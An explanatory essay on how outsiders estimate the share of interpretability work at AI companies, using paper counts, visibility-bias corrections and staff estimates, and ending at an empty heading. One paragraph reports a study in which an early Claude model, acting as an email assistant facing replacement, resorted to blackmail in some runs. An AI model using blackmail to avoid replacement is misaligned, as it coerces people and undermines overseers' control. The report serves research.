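# How to count interpretability work inside AI companies when much of it is unpublished or serves several purposes

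## What an interpretability share measures and what outsiders can see

Interpretability is research that explains the behaviour of an AI model, usually by examining the computations inside it. A large language model such as Claude, Gemini or GPT consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training. Engineers design the training but don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell how the model will behave just by looking at the numbers. By September 2026 every leading AI company had a team trying to work out what its models were doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Three of those companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also publish enough about safety for outsiders to attempt a count.

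People who fund or study AI safety often ask how much of it is interpretability. One practical reason, given in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), is that funders who do not know what the companies already do may duplicate their work. The answer is usually a percentage, which depends heavily on what the counter chose to include and how much the companies chose to disclose.

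### Features, probes and steering vectors

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A single activation rarely stands for anything a person would recognise, because the network spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers train it to rebuild the original activations from this longer list, and they call the entries features. In May 2024 Anthropic's researchers described a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when they turned the feature up, the model brought the bridge into answers on almost any subject. It even recommended driving across and paying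 the toll when asked how to spend ten dollars. The names that people give to features are approximate. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that a feature researchers had taken to mean "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection at all.

An activation probe detects a property chosen in advance. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran prompts labelled as attacks or as harmless through Google's Gemini, saved the activations from a layer near the middle of the network, and trained a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier scores each new prompt, and a score above a set threshold can trigger a safeguard. This takes little extra compute because Gemini computes the activations anyway, and Google DeepMind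 has put such probes into the public version of Gemini. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about cyberattacks, but not whether or how the model uses it.

A steering vector changes activations instead of reading them. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, fed the stories back through the model, and extracted each emotion's characteristic pattern of activations as a vector. They then tested an early version of the model as an email assistant that faced replacement and had learned of an executive's affair. Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

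*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods of this kind into two approaches. Researchers use SAEs for reverse engineering, which means taking the network apart and working out what each part does. Probes belong to concept-based interpretability, in which researchers start with a human concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it. Sharkey and colleagues discuss both approaches under mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that studies the mechanisms a network has learned, but they acknowledge that researchers use the term inconsistently.

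### Units and denominators

An interpretability share is the amount of interpretability work divided by the amount of all safety work. The obvious units for measuring both are papers, people's time, money and computing time, and the share can differ depending on which is used. A team of thirty might spend a year on one long paper while two colleagues write four short ones. Interpretability might also take up a large part of a company's safety staff but a small part of its safety computing, or the reverse.

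A count of papers gives each one the same weight. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities and other, and named this equal weighting as the biggest fault of its analysis. An entry in DeepMind's index of papers and a post on OpenAI's front page are different kinds of publication, and the companies set different bars for publishing them.

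The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), which national statistical offices use to measure research and development (R&D), provides an established standard for counting people's time. It defines a full-time equivalent (FTE) as the hours a person actually spends on R&D divided by the hours conventionally worked in the same period. Suppose that a company has 100 people in safety, of whom 20 do nothing but interpretability and another 20 give it a quarter of their time. Counting only those whose main job is interpretability gives 20%, and counting everyone who works on it gives 40%. The FTE figure is 25%, because the second group's time adds up to five full-time equivalents. The manual warns that counting only main jobs underestimates the work and counting everybody overestimates it. It also recommends classifying people by the tasks they perform rather than by their job titles, which are mostly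 what outsiders have.

Money and computing time are even harder for outsiders to measure. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, observe that AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing, and that the best source so far has been the documents companies file before going public. They add that spending on computing differs from computation performed. Experiments leave chips idle between runs and after failures, while a model's final training run keeps them busy, so a research team's share of the spending can exceed its share of the computation.

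The denominator matters as much as the unit. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* divides safety research by all published research, whereas Delaney and colleagues divide each kind of safety research by safety research as a whole. If interpretability is a quarter of safety research and safety is a fifth of all research, interpretability is a twentieth of all research. "All safety work" can also be defined in different ways. In November 2026 Anthropic's public page for its interpretability team showed 35 posts, compared with 50 for the alignment team, 38 for the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models, and smaller numbers for teams such as economics and science. Interpretability's share is 41% if safety includes only interpretability and alignment, 28% if it also includes the red team, and 15% if the denominator is the posts of all seven teams on the page.

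### What outsiders can observe

The public record of interpretability at these companies consists of papers, blog posts, system cards (the reports that companies publish with new models), team pages, job advertisements, and what staff tell journalists and podcast hosts. Each of these shows that some work exists. For example, Astral Codex Ten drew on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview to explain to lay readers how Anthropic had used a probe to estimate how often the model recognised that it was in a test. An outsider can therefore list that probe, but cannot tell from the description whether it took one engineer an afternoon or a team a month. Team pages are similarly limited. Anthropic's has a mission statement and a catalogue of posts, but no staff numbers, budget or inventory of internal tools. Job advertisements show what a company wants to hire for, which may differ from what its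 current staff do.

Time sheets, team budgets, logs of computing jobs, and internal software would show how much of a company's work is interpretability. Companies keep these records private, and what they have disclosed so far is coarse. In September 2026, The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research. The same article cited a company blog post with two figures for a sample week in July: safety received 6% of the computing power for AI R&D, and 12% of the computing power for R&D driven by AI. These figures are useful and show how much a safety share depends on the denominator, but neither separates interpretability from the rest of safety. The public filing in October gave a total for computing and infrastructure, which was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 according to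 The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), but a company-wide total doesn't show the cost of one research team.

Delaney and colleagues, who sorted 80 company papers by topic, say unpublished work could be a significant gap in their method. They suggest that a company may withhold results that make a model safer because those results can also make it more capable, and the company may not want competitors or foreign governments to have them. They also suggest that some work goes unpublished only because writing a paper is a chore.

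### Correcting for what stays hidden

Hidden work does not automatically distort a share. Let *s* be the true interpretability share, and suppose that outsiders see a fraction *a* of interpretability work and a fraction *b* of other safety work. These fractions are the two visibility rates. Out of every unit of safety work, outsiders then see *as* of interpretability and *b*(1 − *s*) of everything else, and the share they observe is

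*o* = *as* / (*as* + *b*(1 − *s*)).

Dividing top and bottom by *b*, and writing *r* for the ratio *a*/*b*, gives

*o* = *rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*).

Only the ratio survives. An analyst who can estimate how many times as visible interpretability is as other safety work can turn the formula round and recover the true share:

*s* = *o* / (*o* + *r*(1 − *o*)).

Take a company with 100 FTEs of safety work, 20 of them in interpretability, so that the true share is 20%.

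| Interpretability seen | Other safety work seen | *r* | Total seen | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 1 | 30 | 20% |
| 12 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 2 | 36 | 33% |
| 6 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 0.5 | 54 | 11% |

In the top row, outsiders miss 70% of everything and still get the share right, because they miss the same proportion of interpretability work as of other work. Their estimate of the total is far too low, as it is in every row. Their estimate of the share is wrong only when the visibility rates differ, and it can then be too high or too low. If outsiders observe a share of 25% and can only guess that *r* lies between a quarter and four, the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 57%.

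Microbiologists have the same problem when they sequence the DNA in a sample to learn which bacteria it contains. Some species' DNA is easier to extract, which makes those species look more common than they are. *Consistent and correctable bias in metagenomic sequencing experiments* (McLaren, Willis and Callahan, 2019) models this by multiplying each species' true proportion by a detection efficiency, then rescaling the results so they add up to one. With two species, this equation is the formula above. Two of the paper's findings also apply here.

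If *r* stays constant over time, the odds of interpretability (its amount divided by the amount of other safety work) change by the same factor in the observed figures as in reality. For example, if the observed share rises from 20% to 33%, the observed odds double from 1:4 to 1:2, and the true odds also double, whatever the value of *r*. A constant bias therefore distorts a comparison over time less than it distorts a single figure, but *r* does not stay constant if a company tightens its publication policy partway through the period.

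The other concerns calibration. McLaren and colleagues estimate the efficiencies from mixtures of known composition, then use them to correct measurements of unknown samples. Nobody has such a control for an AI company. One year of published time records would supply one, since an analyst could compare the true share with the observed one, solve for *r*, and apply the result to neighbouring years.

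Without a control, *r* has to be estimated by argument. Delaney and colleagues say that mechanistic interpretability is relatively unproblematic to publish, while some research on resisting attacks is safer to withhold because attackers could learn from it. That would put *r* above one. Interpretability staff who mostly build internal tools would pull it down. *r* also depends on the company's other safety work, because *b* is an average over all of it, so a company that moved people from publishable research into secret defences would raise *r* without changing anything about interpretability. When an analyst estimates a share of FTEs from a count of papers, *r* also includes differences in output, so a field that produces twice as many papers per person will look twice as visible.

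### Unseen work, mistaken purposes and disputed definitions

The formula deals with work that outsiders do not see. Counts also fail on work in plain view.

A counter sometimes mistakes the purpose of the work. Delaney and colleagues accept that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research. Their example is training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique and also made models more useful to customers. Similarly, Kramár and colleagues list interpretability among the keywords of a paper whose practical result is a safeguard in a commercial product. A counter could reasonably file that work as interpretability research, misuse prevention or product engineering. In the company with 100 safety FTEs, suppose that 5 of the 20 in interpretability build such safeguards. A counter who files them as product engineering removes them from both the numerator and the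 denominator and gets 15 out of 95, or 16%, instead of 20%. A counter can also make the opposite mistake and count as safety researchers 10 engineers who do no safety work but use interpretability tools to make the model sell better. That gives 30 out of 110, or 27%.

Other discrepancies come from how people define interpretability. Suppose 8 of the 20 work on probes and steering vectors and the other 12 on reverse engineering. Someone who counts only reverse engineering as interpretability will report 12%, and someone who counts both will report 20%. Both figures are correct, but it would be a mistake to compare one company's 12% with another's 20% without checking that the definitions match.

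Analysts have to define interpretability before they correct for visibility, because the visibility ratio *r* depends on the definition. Suppose outsiders see 9 of the 12 FTEs on reverse engineering, 3 of the 8 on probes and steering, and 24 of the 80 on the rest of safety. On the broad definition, which includes probes and steering, *r* is 2, as in the middle row of the table. On the narrow definition, probes and steering count as part of the rest of safety, so the observed share becomes 9 out of 36, or 25%, and *r* rises to about 2.4. An analyst who kept *r* at 2 would estimate the share at 14% instead of the true 12%.

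## Counting papers from three companies

In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues published a count of safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They collected 80 papers published between January 2022 and July 2024 and classified 19 (24%) as mechanistic interpretability. The figure describes the companies as they were more than two years ago, but it is still worth examining because they released their code and list of papers, and we now know which papers they missed and how the omissions affected the count.

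### Which papers counted

A paper counted as a company's own if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author gave the company as an affiliation. Delaney and colleagues went through the three websites by hand. They also wrote a program to search arXiv, a server where machine-learning researchers often post their papers, for titles with safety-related words, and read through the results. For DeepMind, they left out papers from before April 2023 by Google Brain, a separate AI group inside Google that merged with DeepMind that month.

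The count included only papers on "safe AI development", meaning work that makes AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. A company's safety staff may do much work outside this definition, such as fixing problems in models already in use or making models harder to steal. A wider definition would have increased the total and probably lowered interpretability's share of it, since most of the added work would have been on other subjects.

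The authors sorted the papers into eleven categories, which they based on existing research agendas and conversations with experts. They read each title and abstract, chose the category that fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices. The mechanistic interpretability category covered tools that translate a model's weights, the numbers set during training, into concepts that people can understand. A paper that used probes to tell whether a model was lying could have gone there or into the honest AI category. Each paper counted towards only one category, even if part of its work belonged in another.

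### The error in the first version

The first version of the study included only 61 papers because a coding error had left out the rest. Of those 61, 17 (28%) were about mechanistic interpretability. Delaney and colleagues finished a corrected version on 25 September 2024.

The correction added 19 papers, only two of them on interpretability. If no papers moved between categories, the error had left out 2 of the 19 interpretability papers (11%) and 17 of the 61 papers on other subjects (28%). Interpretability was therefore about 1.24 times as visible as other safety work, and putting *r* = 1.24 into the formula from the previous section turns the old 28% into the new 24%. Analysts can rarely check the formula this way. They can here only because the corrected list includes the papers the faulty program missed, though it still excludes work the companies never published.

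The corrected text still attributes "12 out of the 17" interpretability papers to Anthropic, which fits the first version, but the category now has 19. If the correction only added papers, Anthropic wrote between 12 and 14 of the 19, or 63% to 74%. Counting the entries in the paper's public spreadsheet would give the exact number. Either way, Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so the pooled 24% is a poor guide to Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which had five such papers between them in the first version.

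### Interpretability papers that the search missed

A month after the correction, Stein-Perlman linked to the study in *IAPS* (2024), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team commented that the data missed about half of the team's output for the period, and he named three missing papers. Delaney replied that both searches had missed most of this work because the company's website did not link to it and the titles contained none of the program's search terms. Interpretability papers are probably prone to this. A paper on a better way to train sparse autoencoders may name the method in its title and not mention safety until the abstract, if at all.

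Conmy also listed two blog posts by the DeepMind team and compared their standard to that of Anthropic's Circuits Updates, which the study had counted. Delaney explained that Anthropic called the Updates a paper on its website, and that the authors preferred to accept each company's own label. They applied this rule consistently, but it favours a company that calls its research notes papers over one that publishes similar notes as blog posts.

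Two more papers belonged on the list only under a broad reading of "mechanistic interpretability". Conmy thought a broad reading was fair because the study's category for human feedback seemed to include almost any paper that mentioned aligning a model after its main training.

Adding the three missing papers to the corrected count would give 22 out of 83, or 27%. Also adding the blog posts would make it 28%, and including all seven items would make it 30%. Delaney rightly declined to add the papers, because adding them for one company after one reader pointed them out would have meant treating the companies inconsistently. An OpenAI researcher who worked on resisting attacks might have produced a similar list, but nobody asked for one. Conmy's list shows that the search missed work, but it doesn't show that 24% is too low. The omissions matter more for comparing the companies, because three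 papers is a lot compared with the five that DeepMind and OpenAI had between them in the first version.

The human-feedback category affects interpretability's share much more than any of the missing papers does. It was the largest category in the first version, with 21 of the 61 papers. This line of work began as safety research and also made models more useful to customers. An analyst who treated all of it as product development would have counted 40 safety papers, 17 of them on interpretability, and reported a share of 43% instead of 28%.

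Stein-Perlman made a more general complaint, that counting papers is crude because it ignores their quality. For his *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, he planned to have safety researchers score each paper, so that he could compare the companies on research adjusted for quality. He dropped the plan, largely because he expected trouble finding people to do the scoring. He also thought that a small company deserved more credit than a large one for the same amount of research, but found the companies' size too hard to measure.

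### Whether interpretability is easier to publish

So far the missing papers were all public. The count also leaves out unpublished research and, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge, anything that the companies shared in a form other than a paper. With 19 interpretability papers and 61 others, the formula for the true share becomes

*s* = 19 / (19 + 61*r*).

If interpretability is *r* times as visible as other safety work, each paper on another safety subject represents *r* times as much work as an interpretability paper.

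| Visibility of interpretability relative to other safety work (*r*) | What the 61 other papers stand for | True interpretability share |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as visible | 244 | 7% |
| Twice as visible | 122 | 13% |
| Equally visible | 61 | 24% |
| Half as visible | 30.5 | 38% |
| A quarter as visible | 15.25 | 55% |

The range from 13% to 38% depends entirely on the assumption that visibility differs by at most a factor of two. It is not a confidence interval, and nobody has measured *r* for any of the three companies.

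There are reasons to think that *r* is above one. As the previous section noted, Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability safer to publish than some research on robustness, the ability of a model to behave well on unusual or hostile inputs. They add that companies may neglect robustness less than the number of papers suggests. Companies can also gain from publishing interpretability research, since impressive results attract technical recruits. Interpretability also suits journals and conferences because academics can do much of it without the largest models.

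Reviewers of the whole field have noticed the same bias towards publishable work. Arb Research, which compiles a yearly survey of technical safety research, admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that one can already write a paper about. Much of interpretability fits that description, but tests of a new model for dangerous abilities fit it less well, because a company may report them only in a system card, which a count of papers leaves out.

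The first version of the study listed 8 robustness papers, 17 on interpretability and 36 on everything else. If the companies published only half of their robustness work but all their other safety work, 8 papers' worth of research would be hidden, *r* would be about 1.2, and the true interpretability share would be 25% instead of 28%. For *r* to reach 2, the companies would have to hide far more of their robustness work, 44 papers' worth out of 52. The argument from robustness therefore supports a modest correction, and anyone who wants to halve the interpretability share would have to show that the companies also withhold a lot of other safety work.

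Other considerations lower *r*. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies might worry about interpretability research hastening burdensome regulation, since governments can more easily demand explanations of AI decisions once the tools exist. That worry would give a company a reason to keep its progress quiet. Delaney and colleagues also expect interpretability to help companies build more useful models, which is a reason to keep some results from competitors.

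Conmy's objection matters here too, because a count includes a piece of work only if the company published it and the counter found it. If companies published interpretability at twice the rate of other safety work, but the search found only half of the published interpretability papers and all the other published safety papers, the two effects would cancel, *r* would be one, and the observed share would be correct. Conmy's estimate covered one team at one company, so it can't establish that this happened. But because it could happen, an analyst can't conclude that the count is too high just because interpretability is easy to publish.

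*r* probably also changed during the study's 31 months. A later count, described below, found some evidence that public AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. If DeepMind cut interpretability papers less than other safety papers, *r* rose, but if it cut both equally, the share was unaffected.

### Larger counts with broader categories

Strauss, Moure and colleagues did a much larger count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at six American universities and five companies (the three that Delaney counted, plus Meta and Microsoft). They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "interpretability" and "testing", then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. That left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the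 companies. A language model then assigned each paper to one of eight categories.

Strauss and colleagues give no percentage for interpretability, which appears only in their charts. The chart of company papers seems to list the categories from largest to smallest, with interpretability fourth, behind testing and evaluation, alignment, and privacy and security. If so, interpretability makes up at most 25% of the papers, because three categories are at least as large. Its share is probably well below that, since Strauss and colleagues describe the companies' work as considerably concentrated in testing and alignment.

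A lower figure from Strauss and colleagues would not contradict Delaney's 24%, because the two studies define both interpretability and the total differently. Strauss and colleagues' category, "Interpretability and Transparency", covers any research that makes AI systems more understandable and accountable. It is broader than mechanistic interpretability, which should raise the share. But their denominator also includes work on ethics, policy, privacy and the effects of products already on the market, which should lower it. Without the number of papers in each category for each company, one can't tell how much of any difference comes from the definitions.

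Strauss and colleagues also treat authors differently from Delaney and colleagues. They split each paper among the institutions that contributed to it, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. This reduces the companies' total from 383 papers to 255. Delaney and colleagues would have counted the same paper as one if an OpenAI researcher was the first author or if OpenAI put it on its website, and otherwise as zero. If interpretability researchers at the companies work with university colleagues more often than other safety researchers do, splitting the papers lowers interpretability's share.

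The two counts are also not independent. Strauss and colleagues took most of their papers from OpenAlex, a public database of research, but it contained nothing from Anthropic. They therefore collected papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI and added Delaney's data for those two companies. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers in Delaney's count, so a separately collected set would have been most useful for that company.

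Strauss and colleagues also applied different rules to different companies. They counted all research from Anthropic and OpenAI as research on generative AI, except system cards, promotional posts and duplicates. Papers from the other companies had to mention a term such as "language model" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. An interpretability paper about a small image-recognition network could therefore be counted if it came from Anthropic, but not if it came from Google.

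Strauss and colleagues also count citations, which gives more weight to influential work. But a citation total can depend heavily on a single paper. They mention that their data seems to be missing an OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. OpenAI's papers in the data have 17,709 citations in total, so adding the missing one would increase that number by almost three quarters. Interpretability's share of the citations would then fall without any change in interpretability research.

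Some lists use even broader headings. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* has 44 papers on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, but also 12 on data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to particular examples in its training data. Data attribution fits a broad definition of interpretability because it explains behaviour, but someone counting attempts to reverse-engineer a network would leave it out.

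### Counts from 2026

The most extensive count from 2026, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers academic conferences. It used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The model classed 2,328 papers as AI safety and 657 of those, or 28%, as interpretability, the largest of 17 subjects. That is close to the 24% for the three companies, but most of the papers came from elsewhere, and the published summary does not break down each company's papers by subject.

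The number of papers credited to a company depends heavily on the rule for assigning them. Google DeepMind researchers helped write 107 of the safety papers, but DeepMind was counted as the main organisation behind only 42. A first-author rule like Delaney's is closer to the stricter measure. It leaves out a lot of work that company researchers contributed to, though Delaney's search of company websites recovers some of it.

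Conference papers are also an unrepresentative sample of safety work. The 2026 count omits workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which seems to affect control and model organisms most. It includes only nine papers on control, meaning methods for keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. If researchers publish such work mainly in reports and on company blogs, interpretability will make up a larger share of conference papers than of safety research as a whole. Counting explainable AI as interpretability, however, would raise the share above the one reported. The count put this older field, which tries to justify a model's decisions to the people affected, in a class outside safety.

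The 2026 count of company publications described in the previous section measured safety's share of all research and gave no figure for interpretability. In the LessWrong discussion of the count, a reader pointed out that the author had collected posts from Anthropic's main research page but missed a separate blog where the company's alignment researchers publish. The reader listed fifteen examples, most of them apparently about training and testing models. The author agreed that a second version would have to include the blog.

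This omission made Anthropic look less concerned with safety than it was in the answer to the original question. It would also make interpretability's share look too large, because it mostly leaves out other kinds of safety work. The previous section counted 35 interpretability posts and 50 alignment posts on Anthropic's page, so interpretability was 41% of the total. If the page had been missing 15 alignment posts, the correct figure would have been 35%.

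Another reader doubted that public data could answer the question. The reader thought the important quantity was the fraction of work on the most advanced language models that goes to safety, and companies publish little of their work on those models. DeepMind can freely publish its research on science, for example, which makes safety look like a smaller part of what it does. The author replied that successful results should at least become public after about six months. The reader disagreed, saying that companies rarely share research that improves their best models, though many still publish safety work, even when it is commercially useful.

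The reader's argument is stronger than the author's when the denominator is all research. But interpretability's share is measured against safety work alone, so secret capabilities research doesn't affect it. Secret safety research still could, and if it is only delayed, as the author suggests, the effect depends on whether all kinds are delayed equally. If every kind of safety work came out six months late, a count would describe the company as it had been six months earlier. If interpretability papers came out promptly and other safety papers took a year, interpretability's share would look too large while safety research was growing, and the error would shrink once growth stopped. Someone could detect that kind of delay by repeating a count for the same period a year or two later and finding that the share had fallen.

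## Counting people from team pages, news reports and job advertisements

Counting people avoids some of the problems with counting papers. A researcher counts once whether her team publishes ten papers a year or none, and nobody has to decide whether a blog post is a paper. But companies rarely disclose how many people work on each topic, so outsiders estimate the numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles, news reports and job advertisements. Their estimates can differ widely. Published figures for OpenAI's safety staff range from 15 to about 200.

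### One label for each organisation

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese listed the organisations he could find that did technical AI safety research and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. He listed policy, governance and advocacy groups separately. The technical list has 67 active organisations and 604 FTEs. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, together 14% of the total. Most of the others work at charities, universities, start-ups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

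McAleese told a reader that he had based his numbers on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn, and what the organisation had produced and by whom. He called the final figure an intuitive guess. For the companies, he also looked at published research agendas, and he counted teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. His total therefore leaves out an engineer who spends one day a week on safety, although she would count as a fifth of an FTE under the OECD's definition.

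Because he relied partly on outputs, his count can miss some of the same people as a count of papers. An outsider can easily identify a researcher with three interpretability papers, but a colleague who maintains the team's software may have a generic job title and no papers. The share in this dataset, 20%, is close to the 24% that Delaney and colleagues got from company papers, but the two figures describe different groups of organisations and could both be wrong for the same reason.

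A bigger problem is that McAleese gave each organisation only one category, which works for a small group with one subject but not for a large company. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, even though the company also has teams for alignment and for stress-testing models. OpenAI's 15 count as "LLM safety" (the safety of large language models). Google DeepMind's 30 are in a miscellaneous category, although McAleese gave its mechanistic interpretability team, which now also works on other safety problems, as an example of the teams he meant to include. The interpretability count therefore includes some Anthropic staff who do other work and omits some DeepMind staff who work on interpretability.

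### Recomputing the share

Ten active organisations have the interpretability label. Anthropic is the largest, followed by Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability services, with 29 FTEs. Together the ten have 122 of the 604 FTEs, or 20%. The table shows how this share changes when only the treatment of the companies varies and the staff numbers stay the same.

| Treatment of company staff | Interpretability FTEs | Share of 604 |
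|---|---|---|
| Labels as published | 122 | 20% |
| All 40 at Anthropic moved to another category | 82 | 14% |
| 18 of the 40 at Anthropic kept in interpretability | 100 | 17% |
| All 85 at the three companies counted as interpretability | 167 | 28% |

The second row is fairly plausible. Anthropic and OpenAI both study large language models, so McAleese could have given them the same label. Interpretability would then have fallen from 122 FTEs to 82, and LLM safety would have risen from 82 to 122.

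The 18 in the third row is the size of Anthropic's interpretability team in June 2024, as given in the recruitment post *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024). The figure was fifteen months old when McAleese published his dataset. At the time of the post, the team was growing quickly and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers. If it had made only those seven hires, it would have had 25 members, and the share in the table would be 18%. The 2024 figure doesn't establish how many people did interpretability at Anthropic in 2025, but it shows how much the result depends on that number, which McAleese didn't have.

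The last row is an upper limit because it counts everyone doing safety research at the three companies as working on interpretability. Even a reader who accepts every staff number in the dataset could defend a share well above or below 20%, depending on how those 85 people divide their time.

The labels matter even more if the question is only about the three companies. Under the published labels, 40 of the companies' 85 FTEs (47%) count as interpretability. The share falls to 21% if 18 FTEs at Anthropic and none elsewhere are counted, and to zero if Anthropic is put in another category. Zero is certainly wrong, because the 30 FTEs include DeepMind's interpretability researchers.

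Other organisations may also have interpretability work that is hidden in the same way. The miscellaneous category, which McAleese describes as being for groups whose research is hard to categorise, has 190 active FTEs, almost a third of the total. If a tenth of those people worked on interpretability, interpretability's share would rise from 20% to 23%.

The dataset can't show how the share has changed over time, either. McAleese assumed that every organisation had its present size from the year it was founded, so the dataset contains no interpretability staff in 2020 and 40 in 2021, all at Anthropic, which was founded that year. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 told him that his figure for that year, about 50 people, was too high, and he accepted the criticism.

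### Are the company figures too low?

Several readers thought McAleese had undercounted safety staff at the companies. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, not 30. Another was surprised that he had found so few technical safety researchers at Anthropic and DeepMind, and asked what his criteria were. McAleese replied that, as far as he knew, each company had only a few teams working full-time on safety, but that his estimates might be too low because both companies had grown so fast. He also acknowledged that many other employees might work on safety some of the time, and that together they could add a lot to the real total.

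A third reader compared the dataset with a 2022 version and found that the count of technical researchers for 2016 had risen from fewer than 50 to more than 100. The reader suspected that McAleese kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years, and estimated that the true total might now be 50% to 100% higher than his count. McAleese agreed that he had added organisations, but he had also changed how he estimated past years. He had previously assumed that each organisation grew steadily from one person, and now assumed that it had its full size from the start. Some of the increase therefore came from the change in method, which weakens the case for such a large undercount today.

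Even a large undercount might have little effect on interpretability's share. If each of the three companies had twice as many safety researchers as McAleese estimated, the total would rise by 85 to 689. If all 85 worked on other kinds of safety, interpretability's share would fall from 20% to 18%. If the 40 at Anthropic did interpretability and the rest did not, as the dataset's labels imply, the share would rise to 24%. The readers' objections are good reason to distrust the field's size in this dataset, but they don't show whether the dataset over- or under-represents interpretability.

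### A much wider count

In March 2026, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported far higher company figures in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. The Indian newspaper Mint also ran the column, under the title *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The companies had declined to give her staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000.

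Glass.ai used a much broader definition of safety than McAleese did. It counted people who keep AI tools secure and people who try to prevent chatbots from harming users' mental health, as well as those who align models with human values. To be fair to the companies, it also included some people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who are usually outsiders paid for reporting faults. Olson warned that the search had probably still missed some relevant staff.

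The estimate for Anthropic was 119. The company objected that this "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI, and said that safety was part of all its key teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also thought their figures were too low. None of the three offered a better number, so their objections are hard to assess. All three may be right if the count includes anyone whose job involves some safety work.

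Mint's text of the column gives no separate figure for OpenAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary on a news site, attributes about 200 of the 373 to OpenAI and two or three to xAI, which would leave about 50 for Google DeepMind. This breakdown is second-hand, but the OpenAI figure has better support. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), an entry in a live blog of the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, reports that Zico Kolter testified that roughly 200 people worked on safety at the company. Kolter chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board.

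### How OpenAI can have 15 safety staff and 200

Much of the work done by the teams Kolter described is essential to running a chatbot safely but would not count as technical safety research in McAleese's sense. The safety systems team builds guardrails and runs evaluations, and the preparedness team applies OpenAI's framework for severe risks. The alignment team helps train models to act on human values. A model policy team writes the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and other teams carry out investigations.

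His figure of 15 is close to an older count of a narrower group. Fortune (2024) reported in August that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, and that only about 16 of them remained.

| Count of OpenAI staff | Date | Who counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | August 2024 | People working on AGI safety | about 16 |
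| McAleese | September 2025 | Teams working full-time on technical safety research | 15 |
| Kolter's testimony | 2026 | All safety teams, including guardrails, model policy and investigations | about 200 |

The figures could both be right without a thirteenfold expansion, because about 15 people could work on long-term technical research inside a safety organisation of 200. OpenAI may well have hired more safety staff between these dates too.

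The choice between these totals can matter more than anything an analyst finds out about interpretability itself. If ten people at OpenAI work on interpretability, they make up 67% of a safety staff of 15 but only 5% of a safety staff of 200. At Anthropic, McAleese's figure of 40 would be 34% of the 119 people Glass.ai found, and the team of 18 from June 2024 would be 15%. The 15% is especially unreliable because it compares a 2024 team with a 2026 workforce.

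The wider company totals also change interpretability's share of the field. Replacing McAleese's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic with 200 and 119, while keeping the 122 interpretability FTEs, raises the total from 604 to 868 and lowers interpretability's share from 20% to 14%. This isn't a better estimate, because it applies a broad definition of safety to two companies and a narrow one to everyone else. But combining figures from three published sources can easily produce a fall of six percentage points even if no researcher changes jobs.

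### What job advertisements can show

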